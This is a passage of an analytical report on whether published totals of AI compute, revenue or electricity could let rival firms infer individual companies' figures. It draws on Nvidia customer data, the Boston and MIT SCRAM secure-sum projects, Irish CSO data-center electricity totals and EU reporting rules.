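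The exact totals can also be used to check Epoch AI's estimates for the five buyers as a group. Epoch AI estimated that the five accounted for over 55 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the year to January 2026, and the exact share was 54.5 percent. Estimates for single quarters could be much further off. Anyone who assumed that the "just under 50 percent" figure in April 2025 excluded Meta would have estimated the five's share at about 60 percent, but the Hyperscale total was 45 percent.

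### A company that subtraction did isolate

Three months later, Nvidia accidentally gave a much better example of differencing when it moved one customer into the Hyperscale group because the customer's business model had changed. It republished the earlier quarters as if the customer had always been in that group, so subtracting the original Hyperscale figures from the republished ones gives what the customer paid, to about the nearest million dollars.

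| Quarter ending | Hyperscale as published in May 2026 ($ million) | Hyperscale as published in August 2026 ($ million) | The moved company ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 17,599 | 22,260 | 4,661 |
| July 2025 | 23,883 | 24,168 | 285 |
| October 2025 | 30,340 | 35,140 | 4,800 |
| January 2026 | 33,814 | 42,213 | 8,399 |
| April 2026 | 37,869 | 43,050 | 5,181 |

This method doesn't require analyst estimates, capital spending data or assumptions about market shares. It works for a group of any size because the other companies' figures cancel out. It also shows when the company was buying and when it had almost stopped.

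The moved company is unnamed, but in Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SPCX Now Accounts for 5% of Nvidia Revenue* (2026), the investor Gene Munster identifies it as SpaceX, which owns xAI. This is plausible, but the numbers don't fit well. Munster puts SpaceX at about 3 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending in April 2026, while the subtraction gives 6.3 percent. An article on Webull puts SpaceX's capital spending on AI at $13 billion in 2025, but the moved company paid Nvidia $18.1 billion in the year to January 2026. Outside investors own part of xAI's newer Memphis data center, which might explain some of that gap.

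If the moved company is SpaceX, this is a rare chance to compare one of Epoch AI's company estimates with a true figure, and the estimate looks much too low. Epoch AI attributes around 3 percent of Nvidia's AI chips to xAI, but the moved company accounted for almost 8 percent of data-center revenue over the two years to January 2026. Epoch AI counted mainly the chips running in xAI's data centers and warned that this count would lag behind deliveries. However, leaving out the large final quarter only lowers the revenue share to 6.4 percent.

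The subtraction no longer works for newer quarters because Nvidia now publishes only a combined figure for the enlarged group. For the quarter ending in July 2026, Munster had to estimate the company's payments and put them at about $4.8 billion.

### What power capacity adds

A fleet can be estimated from electricity as well as revenue. CoreWeave, which does little besides rent out AI chips, disclosed when it filed to go public that it had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The 197,000 additional chips therefore needed an average of 1,472 watts each, including their share of the surrounding equipment. Epoch AI's separate estimate, based on the specifications of H100 servers, is 1,454 watts per chip.

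For 2025, CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, which had reached 850 megawatts by December. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and divided the new capacity by the power each type of chip needs. This gave 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation. Adding chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed brought the median estimate to 852,000, with a 90 percent range of 811,000 to 866,000.

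That margin of error is only a few percent either way, which is probably too small. The simulation varies Nvidia's sales figures, the delay before installation and the power needs of newer chips, but not how far CoreWeave's purchases differed from the average mix. One of Epoch AI's own checks uses the ratio of chips to megawatts at a large OpenAI data center in Abilene, Texas. It gives 734,000 H100-equivalents in operation, below the 90 percent range of 758,000 to 805,000 for that number. A check against revenue was closer, with $4.9 billion predicted and $5.1 billion reported.

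Even a 10 percent error in the estimate of CoreWeave's fleet would be 85,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of Google's fleet, so adding CoreWeave to a total would do little to hide the size of Google's.

The estimate for CoreWeave is precise because the company once disclosed its chip count and megawatts together, which let Epoch AI work out how to convert between them. OpenAI has disclosed only megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025 into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, with 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

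### What a rival knows that Epoch AI doesn't

Nobody outside the hyperscalers and their suppliers can say whether Microsoft accounts for 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. The estimates match the public totals partly because Epoch AI adjusted them to match. Independent checks on single companies are rare and imprecise. In January 2024 Meta announced that it would buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, which would have been about 12.5 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of all Hopper sales. This is close to the analysts' 11 percent, but Meta never confirmed that it had bought the chips.

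Microsoft is in a better position because it knows exactly what it paid Nvidia, what discount it got and how long its chips took to arrive. It can see how far off the 21 percent is, and if Epoch AI's estimate for Microsoft is too high, the estimates for the other four are probably too low. Microsoft can also subtract its own purchases from the Hyperscale total every quarter. On Epoch AI's shares for 2025, Microsoft is the largest buyer in that total and Meta the second largest. If Meta subtracted its own purchases and used the remainder as an upper estimate of Microsoft's, the estimate would be too high by what Amazon, Google and Oracle bought, which is about 121 percent of Microsoft's figure. The equivalent error for Google's fleet in a five-company compute total was 116 percent. So the total Nvidia already publishes protects its largest buyer about as well as an official compute total would.

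Rivals also estimate each other's capacity, and they have more information than outsiders, but their estimates aren't necessarily correct. Epoch AI's main source for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had a motive to make a competitor look small, and Epoch AI allows for a larger error in this estimate. The other evidence suggests an even lower figure, since Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025.

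Some information also comes from suppliers' announcements. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* in August 2026, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would install another 2 million Nvidia chips by mid-2028. A competitor with a good idea of the size of Amazon's current fleet could use that figure to forecast the fleet's growth over the next two years.

### What an official total would add

An exact total adds little when existing estimates are already close to it. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five hyperscalers accounted for 53 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, and the exact figure was 54.3 percent. Correcting the total would raise the estimate for each company by 2 or 3 percent if the split among the five stayed the same.

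Financial analysts' forecast for a later quarter was even more accurate, if a new member of the hyperscale group is excluded. Hyperscale revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026 was $48.7 billion, which S&P Global (2026) reports was 11.7 percent above expectations. The difference is $5.1 billion, and Munster estimates that the new member paid $4.8 billion. Without that amount, the forecast was wrong by less than 1 percent. For the newest quarter, ending in October 2026, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives hyperscale revenue of $60.1 billion out of $107.6 billion.

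An official compute total would include the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, which Nvidia's figures leave out. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own around 60 percent of the more than 13 million H100-equivalents Nvidia has sold, or roughly 8 million. Their combined fleet is about 14.2 million H100-equivalents, so some 6 million come from other chips. Google's TPUs account for almost 4 million of these. Amazon has disclosed that it has deployed 1.4 million of its current Trainium2 chips, or about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. Most of the remaining uncertainty outside Nvidia's sales is therefore about Google, and an official total would reveal more about Google than about any other company.

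A rough calculation shows how unevenly the gain would fall. Suppose that everyone can already estimate each hyperscaler's fleet with a standard error of 10 percent, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. After the regulator publishes the exact five-company total, the errors become:

| Target | Outsider's error | Microsoft's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 7.0% | 5.8% |
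| Microsoft | 8.7% | none |
| Amazon | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Meta | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| Oracle | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The combined figure reveals almost nothing new about Oracle, because an error about Oracle is tiny next to the errors about the other buyers. It reveals a good deal about Google, reducing Microsoft's error about Google by 42 percent. If Microsoft's errors about Amazon, Meta and Oracle were perfectly correlated instead of independent, its error about Google would fall only to 7.6 percent. The proportions would be the same if everyone started with an error of 20 percent.

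It makes sense to measure the harm of a release by this kind of gain, because a total can fail the pq rule while revealing little, as the five-company example showed, or pass it while revealing a lot. At a *p* of 15, for example, the rule would allow a release that cut a rival's error about Google from 40 percent to 20.

How much a reader gains from an official total is hard to measure, partly because it depends on the reader. A small chip supplier that has never studied the market may learn the most, though Microsoft could probably do the most damage with the information. An official total would also be more trustworthy than any estimate, so someone with two conflicting estimates, like the two for OpenAI at the end of 2024, might be able to use it to decide between them. That would be more useful than a small reduction in average error.

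The choice of starting point matters most when the regulator publishes regularly. Ten releases that each cut a rival's error by a tenth would together cut it by about two thirds, but a regulator that compared each release only with what rivals knew the day before would approve all ten.

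## Secure sums in use: Boston pay data and cyber losses at a few large firms

Two American projects have run secure sums more than once. In Boston, employers pooled pay data so that the city could study pay gaps. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), researchers added up the losses from cyberattacks across groups of firms. The first group had only six firms. Both projects kept the inputs hidden. An average over many salaries reveals little about any one of them, but the MIT researchers found that their results could expose individual firms.

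### The Boston pay computations

The City of Boston and the Boston Women's Workforce Council started their project in 2015 to find pay inequities. The data owners would have trusted a third party with salaries, but no third party was willing to hold them. Even a major local university that had agreed to do the study was unwilling to accept liability for a leak. A trusted party could also have received a subpoena for the data. Secure aggregation solved both problems because no third party had to hold the data.

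The computations ran until 2017. According to Baccarini and colleagues, the later ones had more participants and also broke the results down by race. Finer breakdowns give the public more information, but each average can then include fewer employers, since an employer with nobody in a category adds nothing to it. The designers advised having at least five contributors but gave no measurement of how much protection five would provide, which Baccarini and colleagues set out to measure.

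### Measuring what an average gives away

Their measure is entropy. If an attacker gives each possible value *x* of the target's figure a probability *p*(*x*), the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

Sixteen equally likely values have an entropy of 4 bits. If the published result leaves only eight of them, still equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits and the entropy loss is 1 bit. For continuous figures, an integral replaces the sum in the entropy formula. The entropy of a normally distributed figure falls by one bit when its standard deviation halves, so a loss of *L* bits multiplies the attacker's margin of error by 2^(−*L*).

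Bits are convenient for repeated releases because successive losses can be added together. When a release cuts a rival's error by a tenth, the loss is 0.15 bits, so ten such releases bring the total to 1.5 bits.

An insider learns the same amount whatever figure it enters, because it can subtract that figure from the total. If the figure is false, everyone else gets a wrong total.

The argument assumes that the insider's figure is independent of the others'. This isn't quite true of hyperscalers, since Microsoft can use its own Nvidia bill to judge public estimates of its rivals. But Microsoft can do this before any total is published, so its starting uncertainty should already reflect it.

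If salaries are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the target's information loss to an insider who learns the sum is ½ log₂(1 + 1/*n*) bits, where *n* is the number of people besides the insider and the target. The loss doesn't depend on how widely salaries vary, because the others' combined variance is always *n* times the target's, so knowing the sum multiplies the insider's variance for the target's salary by *n*/(*n* + 1). Baccarini and colleagues found nearly the same losses for uniform, Poisson and log-normal distributions, including the log-normal usually used to model salaries. Even in the set-up most favourable to the attacker, the loss was only about 0.7 bits.

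Sandhu, Mishra and Pathak (2026), in *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction*, calculate the exact privacy losses when an outsider sees a sum of figures drawn uniformly from 0 to 99. The paper is mainly about building secure sums from sealed-bid auctions, but the losses come from the sum itself, so they apply to any protocol. One of four providers can subtract its own figure from the total, so it learns as much about the others as an outsider who sees a sum of three.

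| Figures in the sum | Providers, including the insider | Exact loss for uniform figures (bits) | Loss from the normal formula (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 0.721 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.316 | 0.292 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 51 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The normal formula works well for five or more figures but understates the loss for two, the case an insider among three providers would face, since it knows its own figure. Uniform figures have a minimum and a maximum, so few combinations add up to a total near either extreme. For example, if the minimum is 0, a sum of 0 means that every figure is 0.

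These are also averages over all the values the target's figure might take. If two figures are summed, and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 15, a target whose figure is 7 loses 0.44 bits on average, while one whose figure is 0 or 15 loses 1.23 bits. A company that knows it is unusually large would want the loss for its own figure, and Baccarini and colleagues include a version of the measure that gives this.

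They also express the loss as a percentage of the starting entropy. For log-normal salaries, five contributors besides the insider and the target keep the loss below 5 percent, and 24 bring it down to 1 percent. That would mean seven contributors in all for the 5 percent level and 26 for the 1 percent level, both more than the five that the Boston designers recommended.

The percentages are harder to interpret than the bits because the entropy of a continuous figure depends on its unit. By the formula for normal distributions, the loss with 24 others is 0.029 bits. If that is 1 percent of the starting entropy, the starting entropy was about 3 bits. Expressing the same salaries in a unit a thousand times smaller would add 10 bits to the starting entropy. The loss with five others would then drop from nearly 5 percent to about 1 percent, even though the attacker would learn just as much. A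 regulator that set its limit as a percentage could meet it by switching from H100-equivalents to a smaller unit, which wouldn't work with a limit in bits.

### What a second run adds

The Boston project ran several times with overlapping groups, so Baccarini and colleagues also analyzed two runs in which nobody's figure changes. They found that contributors are best protected when half of the original group stays and the other half is replaced. With that overlap, taking part a second time reveals only about 30 percent as much about the target's figure as taking part the first time.

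An overlap of half is a compromise between two risks. If the target takes part in both runs, new contributors give the attacker another sum that includes the target's figure, so a high overlap is safer. If the target takes part in only one run, the attacker can subtract one total from the other, and a high overlap leaves little besides the target's figure, so a lower overlap is safer.

Let *n* be the number of others in each run and *c* the number who are in both. In the normal model with equal variances, the combined loss is

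½ log₂(1 + 2/(*n* + *c*)) if the target is in both runs, and

½ log₂(1 + *n*/(*n*² − *c*²)) if it is in only one.

The first falls as *c* rises and the second grows, and they are equal when *c* is exactly half of *n*. With four others in each run:

| Others who are in both runs | Loss if the target is in both (bits) | Loss if the target is in only one (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
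| 1 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.16 | everything |

One run alone reveals 0.16 bits. In the last row, the second run reveals nothing more if the target is in both runs, because the total is the same. If the target has left or joined and nothing else has changed, subtracting one total from the other gives the target's exact figure. This is how Nvidia's republished figures exposed the customer it had moved between groups.

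For three or more runs, Baccarini and colleagues report that the best arrangement depends only on how much each pair of runs overlaps.

A regulator could hardly follow this advice with hyperscalers, because replacing half the contributors requires a supply of similar companies, and there are no others of that size to bring in. It would have to keep the same five every time and make sure that none dropped out. The companies' fleets also grow from quarter to quarter, so a second total over the same five would reveal something about each company's growth. The two-run analysis leaves this out because it holds the figures fixed.

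### Why the averages don't carry over to hyperscalers

The equal-variance formula's 0.2 bits for five hyperscalers assumes that the insider is equally unsure about everyone. If σ_target is its uncertainty about the target and σ_others is its uncertainty about the rest of the group combined, with independent normal errors, the loss becomes

½ log₂(1 + σ²_target/σ²_others).

The number of contributors now matters only through σ_others.

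| Uncertainty about the others, relative to the target | Loss (bits) | Share of the original margin of error that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as large | 0.16 | 89% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 71% |
| Half | 1.16 | 45% |
| A quarter | 2.04 | 24% |
| A tenth | 3.33 | 10% |

The first row applies to an attacker when four other people's salaries are unknown. If Microsoft knew every rival's fleet to within a standard error of 10 percent, as in the earlier calculation, its position with respect to Google would fall between the second and third rows. The five-company total would then reveal to Microsoft 0.80 bits about Google's fleet, four times what the equal-variance formula gives, and only 0.02 bits about Oracle's.

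The loss is larger if Microsoft finds Google harder to estimate than the others, which is likely, since Google designs most of its own chips. If Microsoft's error is 15 percent for Google and 5 percent for each of the others, the total would reveal 2.1 bits about Google's figure and reduce Microsoft's error for Google to 3.4 percent. A total over only Google, Microsoft and Amazon would reveal 2.6 bits.

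The last row of the table is an extreme case for the five-company total. If Microsoft's uncertainty about Google were 1 million chips, Microsoft would need to know the other three companies' combined 5.8 million chips to within 100,000, or less than 2 percent. Public estimates are much less precise than that. In the three-company total, Microsoft would only need to know Amazon's fleet to within 4 percent, which a well-informed rival might manage.

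Larger losses also undermine the case for measuring disclosure by entropy. Baccarini and colleagues acknowledge that entropy treats all bits alike, although the first digit of a salary is far more useful to an attacker than the last. They argue that this hardly matters for averages, since the attacker never learns even one whole bit. They also report that min-entropy, which measures how likely an attacker is to guess the figure in one try, shows similar trends. The argument about averages fails for hyperscalers if the loss is 2 or 3 bits. The regulator would then do better to estimate how close a rival could get to the true figure, in chips or as a percentage.

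### Cyber losses at six large firms

MIT's project is closer to the case of hyperscalers, because its first contributors were a small group of large companies. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the platform, whose name stands for Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement. Firms encrypt information about their defences and their losses from cyberattacks, and a central server adds up the encrypted entries. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* quotes the team as explaining that the result stays locked until every participant has used its own key. Any single firm can therefore stop the release.

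The team recruited seven large companies for the first computation, which covered two years of losses. *Mind the Gap*, a later paper from the project by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, gives the number as six. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that one firm had formatted its data incorrectly, which may explain the difference. Such mistakes are hard to fix in a secure sum because nobody can look at the individual entries.

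The computation used only additions and counts that the designers had chosen beforehand. It calculated how many firms had adopted various defences, how often incidents happened and how much each kind of security failure had cost. MIT News reported that the three most expensive kinds, including failure to prevent malware, had each cost the group more than $1 million.

One published result revealed every firm's answer to a question. All the companies had said that they blocked access to unauthorised ports (entry points to a network), yet attacks through such ports caused high losses. The protocol could not keep individual answers secret once a unanimous count was published. If the count had been five out of six, the one firm that answered no would have known that all the others had answered yes.

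Small groups are more likely to be unanimous. If each firm independently has a 90 percent chance of using some defence, six firms will all use it 53 percent of the time, but 25 firms will all use it only 7 percent of the time. The SCRAM team recognised a similar problem with losses. It told Help Net Security that a larger sample would make the size of a single incident less likely to leak, and that it planned to collect more incidents.

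### A larger group with only three losses

The team later ran SCRAM with 25 large American firms that belonged to one organisation for sharing security information. Reynolds and colleagues describe what came out. There were 22 security controls, such as staff training and backups, and for each of them the platform released

- the average maturity rating;
- the number of firms that gave each of four possible ratings;
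- how often the control had failed and contributed to a loss;
- the losses that firms attributed to it.

It also released the number of incidents, the total loss, and the number of incidents in each of five size bands, for a total of 161 figures about 25 firms.

Several features of this design limit what a reader can infer. The designers fixed the outputs in advance, so nobody could keep asking new questions until one of them isolated a firm. They used bands instead of exact amounts for incident sizes. Reynolds and colleagues don't name the organisation, so an outsider doesn't know which 25 firms were involved. A regulator couldn't hide the contributors' identities in this way for compute, because the hyperscalers are well known.

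Over two and a half years, the group reported four incidents, which affected only three firms and cost $580,000 in total. The other 22 firms contributed zeros to the loss total, so the 25-firm sum protected the affected firms' privacy about as well as a sum of three firms would have.

Reynolds and colleagues needed a figure for a large loss to fit their risk model. The bands showed that two firms had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000, and the third between $5,000 and $50,000. The researchers subtracted $50,000 from the total for the smallest loss and at least another $50,000 for the middle one. This left $480,000 for the largest, and they used $450,000 to allow for the ambiguity.

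The $480,000 isn't a strict upper limit, because the smallest loss could have been as low as $5,000. The published figures imply that the two larger losses must total between $530,000 and $575,000, so the largest is at least $265,000. Its band caps it at $500,000.

An insider could make a much better estimate. Suppose the firm with the middle loss had lost $80,000. Without any outside information, it could subtract that from the total and conclude that the largest loss was between $450,000 and $495,000, which is within about 5 percent of the midpoint. If the same total had included substantial losses from 20 other firms, the firm could have learned very little about any one of them.

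The breakdown of losses by control further narrows what a single incident could have cost. When a firm blamed an incident on several controls, SCRAM divided the loss equally among them, up to a maximum of five. The losses attributed to multifactor authentication (logging in with more than a password) came to $15,000. If only one incident involved that control, it must have cost $15,000, $30,000, $45,000, $60,000 or $75,000, depending on how many controls the firm blamed. The same release includes counts of control failures, which show whether there was only one.

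Adding contributors doesn't solve this problem if most of them have no losses. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) presents SCRAM data from 84 municipalities and uses a rate of 0.016 incidents per municipality per year. If the rate comes from the same group, the 84 together would have had only about 1.3 incidents a year.

### Fixes for small groups

Magrefty's 2024 thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, used a linear program to test what someone could infer from all of the platform's outputs at once. In this kind of problem, a linear program treats each published figure as a constraint on the hidden inputs and searches for the highest and lowest values a particular input could have. Magrefty found that SCRAM's outputs revealed sensitive information about individual firms.

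A regulator could run the program on a planned set of compute totals before releasing them. It would have to add constraints for what each insider knows, such as the size of its own fleet and a range for each competitor's. If a resulting range was too narrow, the regulator would have reason to drop one of the totals.

Changing the outputs is harder. Differential privacy adds random noise so that a result is almost equally likely whatever one contributor's figure is. At one common setting, the noise on a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4. This hardly matters in a count of thousands, but with six firms, a published count of 4 could easily mean that the true count is 3 or 5. SCRAM has few contributors and its users can tolerate little noise, so Pence (2022), in the thesis *Beyond Cryptography*, proposes an alternative for counts called "deniable privacy" and concludes that it strikes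 the right balance between accuracy and privacy for SCRAM.

Magrefty also judged existing methods inadequate for small datasets and proposed two others. The first turns a number into a series of yes-or-no questions and sets some of the answers at random (randomised response), so no single answer is reliable evidence about the firm. The second sorts similar values into clusters and publishes summary statistics for each, which hides individual values but preserves the overall distribution.

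Clustering depends on firms having similar values. Amazon and Meta have fleets of similar size and could share a cluster, but Google would be alone in its cluster, so the cluster's summary would be Google's own figure. Grouping Google with Microsoft would be no better, because each could subtract its own figure from the cluster's total to get the other's.

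## Quarterly electricity totals for data centers in Ireland

Once a year, Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) reports how much electricity the country's data centers took from the grid in each quarter. A few large sites account for most of the total. In 2025 data centers used 7,663 gigawatt hours (GWh), up 10 percent from 6,973 GWh in 2024. That was 23 percent of all metered electricity in Ireland, compared with 5 percent in 2015. Electricity is only a proxy for compute, but a rival could use it to judge how large a company's sites are and how fast they are growing.

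The CSO first has to identify the data centers, because the readings it gets from ESB Networks, which runs the electricity network, cover about 2.6 million meters and don't show which ones belong to data centers. According to its *Background Notes*, staff look up the names of known data centers and the customers in certain business parks, skipping meters that record less than half a GWh a year. They also examine every meter above one GWh and check what business each of the largest customers is in. There is no agreed definition of a data center, so they look for high consumption without many employees or another explanation, such as a cement works.

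According to the notes, "a small number of data centres" account for most of the consumption. One company can own several data centres, so even fewer companies may be behind most of the total.

### What a rise between two quarters reveals

The total rose from 1,692 GWh in the second quarter of 2024 to 1,793 GWh in the third. Suppose everyone knew that a new data center had opened in July. If every other site had used the same amount as before, the new one would have used the difference, 101 GWh.

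Part of that rise comes from the calendar, because the third quarter is a day longer than the second. At the second quarter's rate, an extra day adds almost 19 GWh. Dividing each total by the number of hours in the quarter gives the average power, which corrects for this:

| Quarter | Consumption (GWh) | Days | Average power (MW) | Change (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2023 | 1,663 | 92 | 753 | |
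| Q1 2024 | 1,659 | 91 | 760 | +6 |
| Q2 2024 | 1,692 | 91 | 775 | +15 |
| Q3 2024 | 1,793 | 92 | 812 | +37 |
| Q4 2024 | 1,830 | 92 | 829 | +17 |
| Q1 2025 | 1,821 | 90 | 843 | +14 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,894 | 91 | 867 | +24 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,956 | 92 | 886 | +19 |
| Q4 2025 | 1,991 | 92 | 902 | +16 |

The CSO notes a slowdown in the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, when consumption fell by 4 and 9 GWh respectively. But those quarters were shorter than the ones before them, and average power rose in both. The changes in consumption come from unrounded figures.

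The new site's average power in its first quarter would therefore be at most 37 MW, provided that the other sites didn't shrink overall. An actual estimate depends on how much the others grew. Average power rose in all eight quarters, by an average of 16 MW excluding the third quarter of 2024. If the other sites grew by that much, the new one accounts for 21 MW. If they grew as slowly as in early 2024, it accounts for 31 MW, and if they grew as fast as in the spring of 2025, only 13 MW. The 21 MW estimate could therefore be off by about half in either direction.

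The existing sites are so much larger than a new one that a 1 percent change in their consumption, about 8 MW, may be a large part of what the new site uses. Unlike the other customers in Nvidia's republished figures, the existing sites don't cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other, because the two totals cover different quarters.

New data centers also tend to fill up gradually. According to the CSO, one may use too little electricity at first to meet the search thresholds. Its growth is spread over many quarters and mixed with other sites' growth. Differencing over time would work best for a very large site that reached full power within a few months. The biggest quarterly rise in the series was 69 MW, in the first quarter of 2022, so no single site can have grown by more than that in one quarter unless others used less.

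Even this limit depends on the readings belonging to the right quarter. The CSO's *Standard SIMS Report* (2025), which describes the statistic's quality, says that some readings are estimates and that the CSO can't tell which. This probably matters little for the largest data centers, since ESB Networks generally monitors them every 15 minutes.

A company with data centers in Ireland could also subtract its own sites' growth, but only after the CSO publishes the figures. The CSO aims to publish six months after the end of the year, so first-quarter figures are about fifteen months old when they appear. A similar delay would make a compute total much less useful to rivals, since AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, but the total would still show them how large the companies had been.

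### What changes between two editions

The CSO's June 2025 edition gives 1,657 GWh for the first quarter of 2024, and its July 2026 edition gives 1,659 GWh for the same quarter. The CSO revises earlier years when it finds more data center meters or removes some that it included by mistake. Apart from rounding, the difference is therefore the consumption of the meters it added minus that of the meters it removed.

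The two editions give the same national total for every year from 2015 to 2024, to the nearest GWh. Wherever the later edition raises the data-center figure, it lowers the figure for other customers. This suggests that the CSO moved meters from one group to the other rather than received corrected readings.

| Year | Data centers, June 2025 edition (GWh) | Data centers, July 2026 edition (GWh) | Change | Change for other customers | Possible range of the true change (GWh) |
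| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 1,760 | 1,762 | +2 | −3 | 2 to 3 |
| 2021 | 4,010 | 4,012 | +2 | −3 | 2 to 3 |
| 2022 | 5,270 | 5,273 | +3 | −3 | 2 to 4 |
| 2023 | 6,335 | 6,339 | +4 | −3 | 3 to 4 |
| 2024 | 6,969 | 6,973 | +4 | −4 | 3 to 5 |

The last column shows how much a second published figure can narrow the range of possible changes. Each figure is rounded to the nearest GWh, so a difference between two of them can be off by up to 1 GWh. For 2017, the data-center figure rose by 2 GWh, so the true rise was between 1 and 3 GWh. The figure for other customers fell by 3 GWh, so the true fall was between 2 and 4 GWh. If the exact national total stayed the same, the rise and the fall were equal, so both were between 2 and 3 GWh.

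This is a tiny amount of electricity. Even 5 GWh a year averages less than 0.6 MW. It may not belong to a single site. A rise from about 2 GWh a year until 2021 to 4 afterward would fit one small data center that the CSO had overlooked and that later grew, but it would equally fit two, one that had been there all along and one that opened in 2022. The CSO could also have added a site that used 10 GWh and removed one that used 6. A single data center can have several meters, so the staff may have found only one more meter at a site they already counted.

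Someone who knew that the CSO had reclassified only one building, and which one it was, would know ten years of its consumption to within about 1 GWh. That margin is a large fraction of the consumption of a site this small, but it would be only a third of a percent for a site that used 300 GWh a year.

If the CSO had rounded to the nearest 10 GWh, it would have hidden this revision almost entirely. The two editions would have agreed in at least nine of the ten years, and the rounding would have changed the 2025 total by less than 0.1 percent. But such rounding wouldn't hide a large site that moved between groups. A regulator that published compute totals would need a rule for such cases. For example, it could correct only future totals when it finds that a company has been counting the wrong chips.

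### Subtracting what companies publish themselves

Any figure that Meta, Google, Microsoft or Amazon publishes for its Irish sites can be taken off the total for the same year. To see how far this could go, suppose that three of them had published figures for 2025 that added up to 4,500 GWh. The remaining 3,163 GWh would belong to the fourth company and to everyone else with a data center in Ireland, including firms that rent out space in their buildings. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* gives an estimate of 123 data centers in the country. If a rival could put the consumption of all the smaller operators at 1,000 GWh, give or take 200, it would know the fourth company's figure to within about 9 percent. (The companies' figures in this example are invented.)

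The subtraction works only if the figures cover the same thing. The CSO's total includes only electricity from the grid, while a company may also count power from its own generators. If Amazon rents space in another firm's building and both firms report the electricity, subtracting both figures would remove it twice. Differences in financial years matter less, because the CSO publishes quarterly totals. Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, for example, and the CSO's totals for the four quarters to June 2025 add up to 7,338 GWh.

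Another subtraction is possible using the CSO's own releases, which report that Large Energy Users, a tariff group that includes the biggest data centers, consumed 10,812 GWh in 2025. Subtracting the 7,663 GWh for data centers leaves 3,149 GWh. Some smaller data centers aren't in the tariff group, so its other members, such as factories, must have used at least that much. A rival can't learn anything about an individual data center from the remainder, because it doesn't include any data center's consumption.

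### What Irish law and the CSO's guidance require

Under Ireland's Statistics Act of 1993, the CSO may provide information only in a form that "cannot be directly or indirectly related to an identifiable person or undertaking". The word "indirectly" seems to cover cases where a reader works out a company's figure by subtraction. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* quotes this test and explains how staff should check tables against it.

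Linehan and Dineen generally regard national totals as safe, but they give a counterexample that resembles the data-center total. In it, Ireland has 100 mining companies with a combined revenue of €105 million. Two of them mine uranium and together earn €100 million, with €95 million going to the larger one. Everybody knows that uranium dominates the industry. Linehan and Dineen call the national total "potentially disclosive" because each uranium company could roughly infer the other's revenue. The smaller one could subtract its own €5 million from the total and get an upper estimate of €100 million for its rival, only about 5 percent too high.

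The guidance also explains the dominance and *p*% rules, with examples that treat a total as unsafe if the two largest contributors make up more than 80 percent of it or if *p* is below 25. Under the dominance rule, the Irish total for 2025 would be unsafe if two companies had used more than 6,130 GWh between them. If three companies had each used a third of the electricity, the total would easily pass both tests. Either case is possible with a small number of sites, so an outsider can't tell which is closer to the truth without knowing who owns the sites and how much electricity each site uses.

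The CSO doesn't have to apply a particular rule. Linehan and Dineen leave the decision to the data custodians, the staff responsible for each dataset, and require them to record their reasons. The CSO may well have a written justification for publishing the data-center total, but the public quality report doesn't include one. Its confidentiality section refers to the Statistics Act and European law without explaining why this total is safe.

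Ireland's quarterly electricity totals for data centers would be a poor model for a compute total. The Central Statistics Office (CSO) gets its data from the electricity network, so data centers can't refuse to be counted, whereas hyperscalers could refuse to contribute to a secure sum.

### What the European Union collects and publishes

The European Union (EU) collects much more detail from the data centers themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report every year on each data center whose computing equipment has an installed power of at least 500 kW. They give its name, owner, location and opening date, along with its energy and water use, floor area, waste heat and data traffic. They also give the combined performance rating of its servers, a direct measure of computing capacity. The regulation doesn't include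 this rating among the figures to be made public, even as a total.

For each member state and for the EU as a whole, the public gets the number of data centers in each size category, the totals for installed power, energy and water, and average efficiency figures. The Commission may break the averages down by type or size of data center only if the category has at least three data centers.

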